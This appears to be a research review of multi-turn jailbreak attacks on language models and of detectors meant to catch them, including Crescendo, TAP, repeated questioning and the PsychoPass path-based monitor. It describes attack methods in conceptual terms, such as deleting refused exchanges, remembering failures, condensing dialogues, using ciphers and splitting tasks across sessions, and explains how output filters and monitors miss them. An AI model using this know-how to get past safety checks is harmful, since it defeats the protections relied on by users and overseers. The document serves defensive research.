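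Current models seem to refuse more consistently, although the test was less demanding. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected prompts that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had refused, and sent each one four more times in new conversations. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the refused prompts drew a mixture of refusals and other replies. Jordan left clearly harmful prompts out of this step, so the figures describe borderline requests, where refusals are probably less firm.

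Four samples cannot rule out rare successes. A request with a 2% chance of success per try would fail all four tries 92% of the time, yet would probably succeed within 50. The same problem affects the advice in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) that about three replies per prompt reveal most of a model's observable vulnerability. Luo and Gowda tested small open models, labelled the replies with simple rules, and stopped at five samples. The jailbreak rate they measured rose with each increase in sampling, most steeply at first, as the formula predicts when some requests are much easier than others.

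### Repeating a request inside one conversation

The formula for independent tries does not apply to persistence, because the target reads its own earlier refusals before it answers again. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on try $i$ when all earlier tries have failed, the overall chance becomes

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1-p_i).$$

Suppose the first try has a 2% chance of success, and a refusal cuts the chance for each later try in the same conversation to 0.2%. The chance that at least one of fifty tries succeeds is then 11.2%, compared with 63.6% if each try starts a new conversation. If a refusal instead made the target more likely to comply, repeating the question in the same conversation would work better than starting new ones.

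An earlier refusal can make a model more or less likely to comply with a later request. Jordan asked nine models for critical opinions about types of institution, sometimes after the model had refused a more extreme request on another topic. Compared with asking directly, the earlier refusal raised compliance by 16.8 percentage points on Claude Opus 5 and by 10.7 on Claude Opus 4.5, but lowered it by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five other models. When the second request was a milder version of the refused one, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Opus 5 and fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

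These gains did not extend to requests that models refused on public benchmarks. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. A refusal followed by a milder request produced no significant gain on any of the six models tested, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often than when asked directly. Jordan did not test exact repetition or clearly harmful requests, but the benchmark requests are closer to a jailbreak than the opinion questions are, and their results suggest that persistence is usually the weaker method.

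Jordan also cites a study of multilingual attacks by Singhania and colleagues (2025), in which the attack success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the target's first response was a refusal. The conversation may not explain all of this drop, since the requests that the target refused immediately were probably the harder ones.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) comes closer to plain repetition, though it concerns answers to questions rather than harmful requests. Users pressed eight models up to three times to adopt a particular answer. Repeating that answer worked 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than bad arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). In the cases where a model gave the user's answer at the final turn, it had first adopted that answer after the first push 84.0% of the time, after the second 9.3% and after the third 6.6%. If each push had the same small chance of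 working, the three shares would have been similar. The decline may mean that models become firmer after resisting once, but it would also appear if models gave way easily on some questions and almost never on the rest.

### MultiTurnPSB and the effect of restatement

The most detailed evidence on restatement under pressure comes from medicine. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) extended 466 risky patient questions into four-turn conversations. The questions cover harmful advice, misdiagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and discrimination. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

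The study compared three ways of following up. The fixed attack used prewritten messages that moved from urgency to false authority to emotional pressure. The adaptive attack kept this order but rewrote each message in response to the target's last reply. In the live attack, GPT-4o-mini read the whole conversation and chose the tactics.

| Target and attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
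| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, adaptive | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, live | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

Sheoran and Hao attribute the live attack's advantage to its freedom to choose tactics, but 238 of its 466 second-turn messages to GPT-4.1-mini (51.1%) were generic restatements with no recognisable tactic. Much of the jump at turn 2 may therefore have required little skill.

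The 51.1% figure is the share of messages that were restatements, but the paper's discussion treats it as the rate at which restatement succeeded. The table gives a lower limit on the success rate. At turn 2, about 104 replies were safe. Even if all of them followed restatements, 134 of the 238 restatements, or 56%, still received an unsafe reply. Some of those conversations had already produced an unsafe reply at turn 1, so it is unclear how often a restatement reversed a refusal.

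Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted to the same attacker in the opposite way. The two models' unsafe rates were statistically indistinguishable at turn 1, but Claude's fell at every turn, and by turn 4 GPT-4.1-mini's was 19 times as high. Claude explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth replies. This suggests that Claude treated continued pressure as a reason for suspicion.

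The 19-fold gap overstates the difference for an attacker who needs only one unsafe reply. Claude gave one at turn 1 in 31.8% of conversations, so the attack's success rate against it over the whole conversation must be at least that high. The rate for GPT-4.1-mini could be at most about three times as high. Further pressure on Claude in later turns gained the attacker little.

A better attacker might have succeeded more often. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the attacks on itself, using claims of medical authority and academic framing, the unsafe rate at turn 2 was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. Results from later turns are unusable because Claude increasingly refused to write attacks, reaching 53.9% of conversations by turn 4, and the software passed these refusals to the target as if they were attacks.

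Sheoran and Hao also tested a defence. A classifier processed the conversation and assigned each user message to one of the five risk categories or to a harmless one. If it detected a risk, the software added a warning to the message before sending it to the target. With GPT-4.1-mini as both the classifier and the target, the warnings cut the unsafe rate at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%. The rate at turn 2 was still 46.1% with the warnings.

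The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4, mostly because it assigned the wrong risk category. It missed the risk entirely in only 1% to 7% of cases, so nearly every message still received a warning. This may explain why the defence kept working, and a warning on every message might have worked about as well.

The defence also raised many false alarms. The GPT-4.1-mini classifier flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts, and a version using Claude Sonnet flagged 16. The prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, so the rate for ordinary patients could be considerably lower. Sheoran and Hao nevertheless regard false alarms as the main obstacle to using the defence.

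### How much comes from retrying

A conversation gives an attacker more tries and builds up context. Both help multi-turn attacks succeed, but how much each contributes varies a great deal between models.

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) isolated the effect of context. They wrote 1,500 five-message scripts that begin with general questions and end with a harmful request. They sent each target model the final message once at the end of the full conversation and once alone.

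| Model | Illegal activities, with history | Illegal activities, alone | Offensive content, with history | Offensive content, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | 97.4% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | 66.0% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | 84.6% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | 80.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
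| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, the conversation history accounted for nearly all of the attack's success against GPT-4o Mini. Raising the success rate from 0.7% to 33.5% by resampling alone would take nearly 60 independent tries if every request were equally easy, and more if some were harder than others. On GPT-5, under the same assumption of equal difficulty, two tries would be enough to match the effect of the history. A five-message conversation uses five queries, so an attacker with a fixed number of queries might do as well against GPT-5 by sending the last message repeatedly. For offensive content, the history sometimes made the attack less successful.

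The scripts could not adapt to the target's replies, so a more flexible attacker might benefit more from the context. While developing the scripts, Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that more frequent mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals, which is further evidence against persistence as a general method.

*MultiBreak* (2026) likewise reports that prompts that seem harmless individually can become effective jailbreaks in a dialogue. However, it compared its dialogues with single-turn prompts written by a separate attack program, so differences in the prompts themselves may explain part of the gain.

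In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took dialogues in which people had jailbroken models and condensed each one into a single message, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or Python code. These messages succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time across several models, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original dialogues, and used less than half as many tokens on average.

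The attack can therefore work without an escalating exchange with the target. The result is weaker evidence about whether context matters, since the single message still contains the earlier steps. The list or code format may also help to disguise the request, as Ha and colleagues argue. The people who wrote the dialogues had also seen the target's replies, which probably helped them find an approach that worked. The main consequence for defenders is that an attacker can develop an attack over many turns and then send it in a single message, which gives a conversation detector no sequence to examine.

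*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how the query budget affects attack success by running five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. In one setting, each attack followed its original design with up to 50 queries. In another, every attack had at most ten queries, three retries per turn and no restarts. The study also checked how the results changed when three judges had to agree on a success. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

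| Attack | Up to 50 queries | Up to 10 queries | Up to 10 queries, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Three attacks lost 20 to 35 percentage points with the smaller budget, so much of their original success depended on extra search. Crescendo lost nothing, perhaps because its original design rarely used the additional queries. The stricter definition of success had an even larger effect on Foot-in-the-Door, and it moved the two attacks that had looked strongest into the three weakest.

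Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between the attacks and found that how an attack wrote its next message mattered most. Its rules for revising failed messages and deciding when to restart mattered less. They also repeated whole Crescendo attacks with only random variation between runs. Success rose quickly over the first few runs, and X-Teaming, which used a different prepared strategy each time, eventually reached a similar level. An attacker with one good strategy can therefore benefit from running it again, as Crescendo's ten runs against GPT-4 also showed.

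What the attacker learns from failed tries also matters. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an attack that backtracks like Crescendo, deleting any exchange that does not raise the judge's risk score. The attacker model also keeps a short record of what failed and why. The researchers then removed parts of this design, keeping the limit of 20 queries per run and five runs per request.

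| Version | Success within five runs |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 51.1% |
| Deletes failed exchanges and passes on the judge's explanation, without the compact record | 48.3% |
| Deletes failed exchanges and forgets them | 36.1% |
| Keeps the record but deletes nothing | 35.6% |

Deleting failed exchanges added 15.5 points for an attacker that keeps the record, which fits the evidence that earlier refusals usually make a target harder to persuade. Remembering the reasons for failure added 12.2 points when the attacker had no compact record. Both figures are averages of two experiments, one on Llama 3 8B and one on GPT-4o. The reported percentages suggest that the Llama experiment used only 15 tasks, so small differences, such as the one between the top two rows, may be due to chance.

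About half of the attack's queries ended in deletion, and only 15% to 21% of deletions led directly to an exchange that the attack kept. As with TAP, finer differences in the judge's score were of little use. On one of the two benchmarks, a score above the lowest fifth of the scale made later success two to five times as likely, but scores higher than that added little. Novikova and colleagues accept that their method is largely retrying with memory.

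Novikova and colleagues disagree, however, with Yang and colleagues' (2025) suggestion that repeated sampling may explain most multi-turn jailbreaks. Versions of the attack with the same number of retries differed by 15 points depending on what the attacker remembered, which plain resampling cannot easily explain. But remembering failures would also help an attacker who opened a new conversation for every try, as it does in TAP. Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison with single-turn best-of-N attacks at equal budgets to future work, and they did not test the newest models.

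## Three views on whether defences transfer

A defence built against one strategy, such as Crescendo, transfers if it works as well against another, such as TAP or repeated questions. Whether to expect this depends on what jailbreaks have in common.

Jailbreaks may all share one signature, a measurable pattern that distinguishes them from other conversations, or each strategy may have its own. A third view is that defenders should judge the model's answers instead of trying to recognise strategies. Few researchers commit to any of these views, and some of the evidence fits more than one.

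### One signature for all attacks

One view is that jailbreaks share a common signature, because every successful one makes the target comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Attackers can vary the wording but can't avoid this change from refusal to compliance, so a detector that measures the change instead of the wording should recognise new strategies as well as old ones. Ozmen and Majumdar similarly reason that a multi-turn attack has to move the conversation towards a forbidden region, and that this movement should leave a "geometric fingerprint". So far they have tested the idea only on Crescendo.

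Because the wording of jailbreaks keeps changing, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) argues for studying the model's internal representations as well as its prompts and outputs. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) give some evidence that different types of jailbreak may work in a similar way internally. For each type, they compared a model's activations on the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, and used the average difference as a vector. Subtracting one type's vector while the model was answering often made it refuse other types again, including some that rely on meaningless strings of characters. However, they excluded jailbreaks that need several turns, and they accept that types they didn't study may work quite differently.

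Jailbreaks that share a mechanism may still be hard to detect. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks usually weakened the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. A detector that relied on this representation would therefore have a weaker signal when an attack was working.

The attacker's tactics are another possible source of a common signature. Drawing on research into human persuasion, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to look for eleven cues before it answers, including claims of authority, gradual escalation and continued pressure after a refusal. They kept two attack methods out of the training data to test whether the approach transfers. But escalation describes Crescendo and continued pressure describes a repeated question, so the model could have learned several separate signatures rather than a common one.

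If the attacks share a signature, a detector fitted to Crescendo should work almost as well on TAP and repeated questions, provided that its input includes the change from refusal to compliance. When an attacker repeats a question within one conversation, the user's messages stay the same, so the change can appear only in the target's replies. With TAP, the earlier refusals are in other conversations, so the detector would need the target's activations or a record that links the attempts.

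A detector's failure to transfer would be evidence against a common signature, but one failure wouldn't rule it out, because the detector may have learned accidental features of Crescendo. A better test would train a detector on many strategies and try it on one left out of its training data. If such detectors kept failing despite plenty of data, any common signature would probably be too weak to use. Successful transfer would need checking too, because if both sets of attacks are about explosives, a detector can do well just by recognising the subject. The test should therefore include harmless conversations about explosives.

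### A signature for each strategy

The opposing argument is that a detector learns from an attack's behaviour, which differs between these strategies. Crescendo escalates its requests gradually, TAP tries many variants of a prompt, and a repeated-question attack keeps asking the same thing. The features that distinguish Crescendo from ordinary conversation may be specific to that strategy and reveal nothing about the attacker's intent, which all the strategies share.

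A simple example shows how badly a fitted detector could then go wrong. Suppose it turns each user message into a vector and measures the distance between the first message, $v_1$, and the last, $v_k$:

$$D = \lVert v_k - v_1 \rVert.$$

A Crescendo attack that moves from a history question to a request for instructions has a large $D$, so the detector may learn to treat large values as suspicious. If an attacker repeats a question word for word, all the vectors are identical and $D = 0$. The detector would then rate the attack as safer than almost any ordinary conversation, which is worse than guessing. TAP's single prompt is both the first message and the last, so $D$ is also zero, whatever the prompt's content.

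In *SoK*, a survey of 45 multi-turn methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) classify attacks by how the attacker organises the harmful intent. Crescendo spreads it through a dialogue, so they argue that a defender needs to read the whole conversation. TAP explores several branches, and a defender who examines each branch separately can miss the search. They treat plain repetition as different from both and use it in their experiments as a comparison condition called persistence. On this account, a Crescendo detector could fail on TAP because it examines one conversation at a time.

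Li and colleagues' categories overlap, however. They also class Crescendo among the attacks that revise their strategy in response to feedback, as TAP does. Strategies that share a component could also share part of a signature.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that jailbreaks share a common signature. It tests what Kirch and colleagues call the "universality hypothesis", the idea that the features behind jailbreaks are the same across attack types. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a jailbreak prompt would succeed. The probes often failed on attack methods missing from their training data, and Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features. They acknowledge that universal features could still exist in a form their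 probes can't detect.

Their result also concerns a narrower task than recognising attacks. The probes separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, as Ozmen and Majumdar's detector does. Different strategies could succeed for different reasons even if all attacks, successful or not, shared a feature that distinguished them from harmless conversations.

In a milder version of this view, signatures differ but defenders can learn new ones from a few examples. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes detectors for models that process both images and text. The detectors missed multi-turn attacks when trained without examples of them, but did much better after seeing a handful. The examples and the test conversations seem to have come from the same dataset, so a handful might help less against an attacker with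 a different style. If the finding holds more widely, a defender's main problem would be getting examples of a new strategy quickly.

If each strategy has its own signature, a detector trained on Crescendo should perform at about chance on TAP and repeated questions, or below chance if the features it learned are more common in harmless conversations than in those attacks. Its performance should improve after training on the new strategy. Good performance without that training would count against this view, as long as the subject, conversation length and choice of attacker model couldn't explain it. A classifier that can tell Crescendo from TAP would not be enough to confirm this view, since two strategies can differ and still share a signature.

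### Judging the answer instead

A defender could also try to block harmful answers instead of recognising attack strategies. No list of strategies will ever be complete, because attackers can easily invent new ones or combine old ones. But a jailbreak succeeds only if the target gives an answer that fulfils the harmful request, so a defence that reliably stopped such answers would work against Crescendo, TAP, repeated questions and strategies that nobody has thought of yet.

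This kind of defence might not need to wait for the full answer. According to *TrajGuard* (2026), the target's internal state at the end of a disguised jailbreak prompt often resembles its state after a harmless one, but then drifts towards a harmful region as the target writes its reply. A monitor that detected this drift could interrupt the reply. If the drift occurs in all jailbreaks, it is a kind of common signature, though it appears only once the target has begun to comply.

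On this view, it matters little whether a Crescendo detector transfers. A detector that reads replies might appear to transfer to TAP or repeated questions, but mainly because it would be detecting the harmful answer at the end. Its success should largely disappear if researchers removed that answer. An output check should catch the same harmful content about equally often whichever strategy produced it.

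That last prediction may well fail, because TAP searches for an answer that gets past both the target and any filter, as it did with Llama Guard. An attacker who resamples also gets another chance to pass the filter with each try. The answers that reach these attackers will therefore include a disproportionate share of the filter's mistakes.

Other attacks avoid giving the filter a readable harmful answer. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers to disguise both the request and the answer. Li and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful task across separate sessions and combine the results afterwards, so no single reply contains the finished product. The case for checking only individual answers weakens as attackers rely more on these methods.

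An output check can also come too late. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, point out that when a model can use tools, a single response may run code or write files before a filter can act. Ozmen and Majumdar similarly say that content filters are designed to detect harm, not intent. They see a conversation monitor as a complement to these filters, most valuable before the target has produced anything harmful.

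### Whether the signature belongs to the attacker or the target

Ozmen and Majumdar also ask whether the signature they found reflects the attacker's behaviour or the way a particular model responds. The answer determines when a defender would have to update the detector. A signature of the attacker's behaviour might work for any target but disappear when the attacker changed strategy, while a signature of the model's responses might persist across strategies but need refitting for each new model.

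Their results don't separate the two. They calculated features from the user's messages, the target's replies and the whole conversation, and counted a type of feature as important if it mattered in any of the three. They interpret one of the leading features as the target gradually conceding, which would make it a property of the target, but they don't test this.

They suggest that testing the detector on TAP or repeated questions would help answer the question. This test alone may be inconclusive, because a new strategy changes the attacker's messages and therefore the replies. A better test would run every strategy against every target, with the same attacker model and harmful requests, and train one detector on the user's messages and another on the replies. Repeating exactly the same question within a conversation would be particularly useful because the attacker's messages never change.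 If a detector trained on the replies in Crescendo conversations could predict when a repeated question was about to succeed, the signal would almost certainly come from the target.

In Crescendo, the two sources may be hard to separate because each message builds on the previous reply. One experiment in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* gave the target a whole Crescendo conversation as a single user message. The target's internal representation of the final answer was nearly the same as in the original conversation. The representation therefore seems to depend on the accumulated text rather than on who wrote each part.

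However, the choice of target matters for detectors that read a model's internals. In *TrajGuard*, the drift towards the harmful region happens sooner in some models than in others. Sheta and colleagues tested their gradient-based detector on two models with the same conversations, and it worked much better on one. A detector that reads only the text might depend less on the target, but its input would still include the target's replies.

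### Where the views part

Both arguments about signatures may be wrong to assume that a conversation shows signs of an attack before the harmful answer arrives. Sheta and colleagues argue that a successful Crescendo attacker's messages stay neutral and formal, and that the unsafe content typically appears only in the model's response. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* found that even this response can look benign in the target model's own representations when it follows a Crescendo conversation.

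Even if there is a signal, a detector fitted to one strategy may not work on another. Ball and colleagues' findings suggest that it could, and Kirch and colleagues' suggest that it often won't. These findings can both be true, because subtracting a vector can restore refusals if jailbreaks share even one important component, but predicting whether an unfamiliar attack will succeed requires the shared component to outweigh everything that differs.

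Safety training is a separate matter because it changes the target model. A model trained to resist Crescendo might learn to refuse the harmful content in any form, which would protect it against TAP and repeated questions even if no detector transferred. Or it might learn to refuse only conversations that resemble its training examples. Miah and colleagues criticise existing multi-turn defences for this, and argue that it also leads models to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Someone who thinks only the answer matters would expect training to transfer best when it targets harmful content directly and doesn't depend on examples of any one attack.

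Output checks would make transfer unimportant only if they caught nearly every harmful answer, from every strategy, in time to prevent harm. Otherwise, the value of a conversation detector depends on whether it catches attacks that the output checks miss. A detector that flags only attacks the output checks would have stopped anyway adds some early warning, but also adds false alarms.

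## Whether the course of a conversation gives an attack away

PsychoPass, the detector that Ozmen and Majumdar trained on Crescendo, is a test of whether attacks follow a recognisable course. It represents a conversation as a path through a mathematical space and predicts from the path's shape whether the attack will succeed, without checking any message for harmful content. If the prediction were reliable, a provider could step in before the target wrote anything harmful.

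### From messages to a path

An encoder first turns each message, from the user or the target, into a vector of up to 4,096 numbers. The conversation becomes a series of points $v_1, \dots, v_N$, two for each turn, with similar messages near each other. Ozmen and Majumdar tried two encoders. The lexical one, a word-counting method called TF-IDF, gives each word its own coordinate, which is zero if a message lacks the word and largest if the message uses it often and few other messages do. The semantic one, a neural network called Qwen3-Embedding-8B, places messages with similar meanings close together.

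PsychoPass then summarises the path with a set of features. Path length $L$ adds up the distances between consecutive messages, and displacement $D$ is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last. The longest steady decline, $\text{Str}^{\downarrow}$, is the longest run of steps in which a single coordinate $x$ does not rise:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1} - v_i \rVert, \qquad D = \lVert v_N - v_1 \rVert, \qquad \text{Str}^{\downarrow} = \text{longest run of } x_{t+1} - x_t \le 0.$$

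For example, suppose a path goes through the points (0, 8), (3, 8), (3, 4) and (6, 0). Its three steps have lengths 3, 4 and 5, so $L = 12$. The last point is 6 across and 8 down from the first, so $D = \sqrt{6^2 + 8^2} = 10$. The first coordinate changes by +3, 0 and +3, so its longest decline is one step. The second changes by 0, −4 and −4, so its longest decline is three steps.

Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, so PsychoPass measures declines on the 100 that vary most and records the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of those declines. It calculates every feature separately for the whole conversation, the user's messages and the target's replies. A simple classifier, logistic regression or gradient boosting (a set of small decision trees), learns from 80% of the conversations and predicts the outcome of the rest.

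### How length reveals the outcome

Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks, and 69.6% succeeded. In their first experiment, both classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, which is nearly perfect.

The rule for ending an attack explains most of this. An attack stops as soon as it succeeds, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one always runs to the limit of eight. Any conversation with fewer than eight turns is therefore a success. Turn count alone would give an AUROC of 0.991 if 1.8% of the successes came in the eighth turn. Removing turn count from the features made no difference, because path length also grows with every message and took its place.

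A live monitor couldn't use this cue, since nobody knows how long a conversation will be until it ends. Ozmen and Majumdar identify the problem themselves and recommend that other researchers report results both with and without making conversations equal in length.

### What remains at equal length

The second experiment used only conversations that had reached six turns, and only the first six turns of each. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9% were successful attacks. The table gives averages over ten random splits. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the classifier flagged.

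| Encoder | Classifier | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Logistic regression | 29.5% | 67.5% | 0.672 |
| Semantic | Gradient boosting | 28.7% | 65.9% | 0.653 |
| Lexical | Logistic regression | 32.3% | 68.2% | 0.700 |
| Lexical | Gradient boosting | 31.5% | 69.1% | 0.680 |

The course of a conversation does help predict whether an attack will succeed, but only weakly. An alarm raises the estimated chance of success from about 22% to about 30%. The F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, ranges from 0.400 to 0.437, compared with 0.36 for flagging every conversation.

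The two encoders performed about equally well but relied on different features. The longest decline and the timing of unusually low values mattered most with the lexical encoder, while path length mattered most with the semantic encoder. No feature was reliably important in all four versions. The similar AUROCs are therefore weak evidence that both encoders found the same fingerprint.

Ozmen and Majumdar interpret the longest decline as the target gradually conceding. With the lexical encoder, the feature may instead mostly record when certain words drop out of the conversation. The definition counts steps with no change as part of a decline, and a word's coordinate stays at zero while nobody uses the word, so a word that appears once and never again produces a long decline. The paper reports how much each feature matters but not whether successful attacks have higher or lower values, which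 makes it hard to say what a successful path looks like.

### How early the signal appears

In the third experiment, Ozmen and Majumdar removed turns from the end of the same conversations and retrained the classifier each time. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 4, a recent version of Meta's content classifier, on all five lengths, although their main figure plots only the first three. The PsychoPass results below come from a single split, using logistic regression with the lexical encoder.

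| Turns kept | PsychoPass precision | PsychoPass recall | PsychoPass AUROC | Llama Guard 4 recall | Llama Guard 4 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31.8% | 72.1% | 0.697 | 24.2% | 0.575 |
| 5 | 31.6% | 63.6% | 0.668 | 15.9% | 0.522 |
| 4 | 31.5% | 60.3% | 0.648 | 8.8% | 0.494 |
| 3 | 26.6% | 59.3% | 0.630 | 10.4% | 0.512 |
| 2 | 30.7% | 59.3% | 0.609 | 4.3% | 0.488 |

The five-turn result is the first proper test of early warning, because it excludes every harmful answer from a successful attack. The six-turn versions include the harmful answers from attacks that succeeded in the sixth turn. With five turns, the AUROC falls only slightly, so most of the signal comes from earlier in the conversation.

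Even two turns give an AUROC above chance. The test set contains about 128 successful attacks, so the standard error is roughly 0.03 and the two-turn score of 0.609 is unlikely to be luck. The six-turn AUROC averaged 0.700 with a standard deviation of 0.026, and the scores after two and three turns both fall well below that range, so Ozmen and Majumdar go too far when they describe them as within the normal variation of the six-turn result.

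The comparison with Llama Guard is misleading because every conversation in the test is an attack. A filter that gave all of them the same high score would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The share of conversations each system flagged is more informative. The precision and recall figures imply that Llama Guard flagged about 12% of the attacks at six turns and 6% at two, while PsychoPass flagged about 50% and 42%. But PsychoPass might flag harmless conversations just as often, in which case its higher numbers wouldn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless conversations.

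### The claim that length accounts for 95.1%

Ozmen and Majumdar attribute 95.1% of the "squared discriminability" in the first experiment to length. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the average scores of successful and failed attacks, measured in standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

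where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to $d' = 3.35$, and 0.700 corresponds to $d' = 0.74$. If length and shape are also independent within each group, their squared contributions add up:

$$d'^2_{\text{full}} = d'^2_{\text{length}} + d'^2_{\text{shape}}.$$

The total is $3.35^2 \approx 11.2$, and shape contributes $0.74^2 \approx 0.55$. Length must supply the remaining 95.1%.

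Length clearly dominates the first experiment, but the exact figure of 95.1% means little. The paper presents the calculation behind it as a prediction of the drop in AUROC, but the drop is one of the inputs, so the figure only restates the difference between the two experiments on another scale. The calculation also assumes that lengths are normally distributed, which can't be true of the failed attacks because they all have exactly eight turns. The two AUROCs also come from different sets of conversations, and the second set excludes most of the successes.

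A second piece of theory is meant to explain why short conversations are enough. For one feature whose averages in the two groups lie $\Delta$ apart, with spread $\sigma$, the classifier's error rate is at most

$$P_{\text{err}} \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2}\right).$$

This limit on the error rate falls below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, only if $\Delta$ exceeds about $2.35\sigma$. All the shape features together give a separation of about 0.74, for which the limit is 93%. The evidence for the early signal therefore comes only from the experiment.

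### Attacks and conversations missing from the test

The six-turn cut removes most of the attacks that a defender needs to stop. Of roughly 5,240 successes, only about 640 lasted six turns. The other 4,600, or 88%, ended sooner, after fewer than three turns on average. For a typical successful attack, a warning based on the first two turns would arrive just before the harmful answer or too late. The experiment also can't show whether the shape of these short conversations would have given them away, because they were in neither the training data nor the test data.

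Differences between the targets could explain part of the signal that remains. Crescendo succeeded 48% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, but 80% and 81% against the Mistral and Qwen models. Each model's writing style affects the vectors of its replies. If the gap persists in conversations that reach six turns, a classifier could beat chance by recognising gpt-oss-120b's style and predicting failure. Ozmen and Majumdar pool the four targets, so their results cannot rule this out. Training and testing on one target at a time would prevent the classifier from exploiting differences between targets.

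The larger gap is the lack of harmless conversations. Knowing which attacks will probably succeed could help a provider decide which to interrupt first, but only after it has found them. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) trains a detector for a more useful task, separating jailbreaks from safe conversations. The detector drops the final reply before scoring, so it can't rely on the harmful answer to identify an attack.

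Kumar and Cummings (2026), in *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures*, combine a geometric detector with harmless examples. They had a language model write sets of five questions that indirectly approach one forbidden subject, bomb-making. Most of the harmless sets came from a separate collection of general conversations. The detector uses seven features, including how evenly the questions surround the forbidden subject in vector space and how similar they are to one another.

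In the test, it caught 16 of 18 deceptive sets and flagged 4 of 45 harmless ones. Because these samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 65% to 99% for recall and about 2% to 21% for the false positive rate. With only the first three questions, recall stayed at 89%, but precision fell from 80% to 64%.

None of this detector's seven features depends on the order of the questions, so it does not measure the course of a conversation. It detects sets of questions about a danger that the defender has named in advance. The deceptive sets also share a subject that most of the general conversations lack, so part of the detector's success may come from detecting the topic. Harmless questions about chemistry would make a harder and more relevant test.

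### Repeated questions and TAP as paths

The PsychoPass features behave very differently on the other two strategies. Suppose an attacker asks the same question four times in one conversation and gets an identical refusal each time. Let $r$ be the distance between the question's vector and the refusal's or, for a TAP request, between the prompt's vector and its reply's. The last row of the table describes a coordinate in which the question and the reply differ.

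| Feature | Repeated question, user's messages | Repeated question, whole conversation | One TAP request and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 0 | $7r$ | $r$ |
| Displacement | 0 | $r$ | $r$ |
| Longest decline | 3, the maximum | 1 | 0 or 1 |

Because the user's messages never change, their path length and displacement cannot predict the outcome. The longest decline takes its highest possible value, because its definition counts steps of zero. The software might return an error instead, since it first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is zero here.

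In a repeated-question attack, the conversation alternates between the question and the refusal, so it covers a long distance but ends near its start. Crescendo conversations should rarely alternate like this or end near their start, because each message builds on the last reply. A classifier trained only on Crescendo would have to extrapolate to repeated-question attacks, and its score could be too high or too low.

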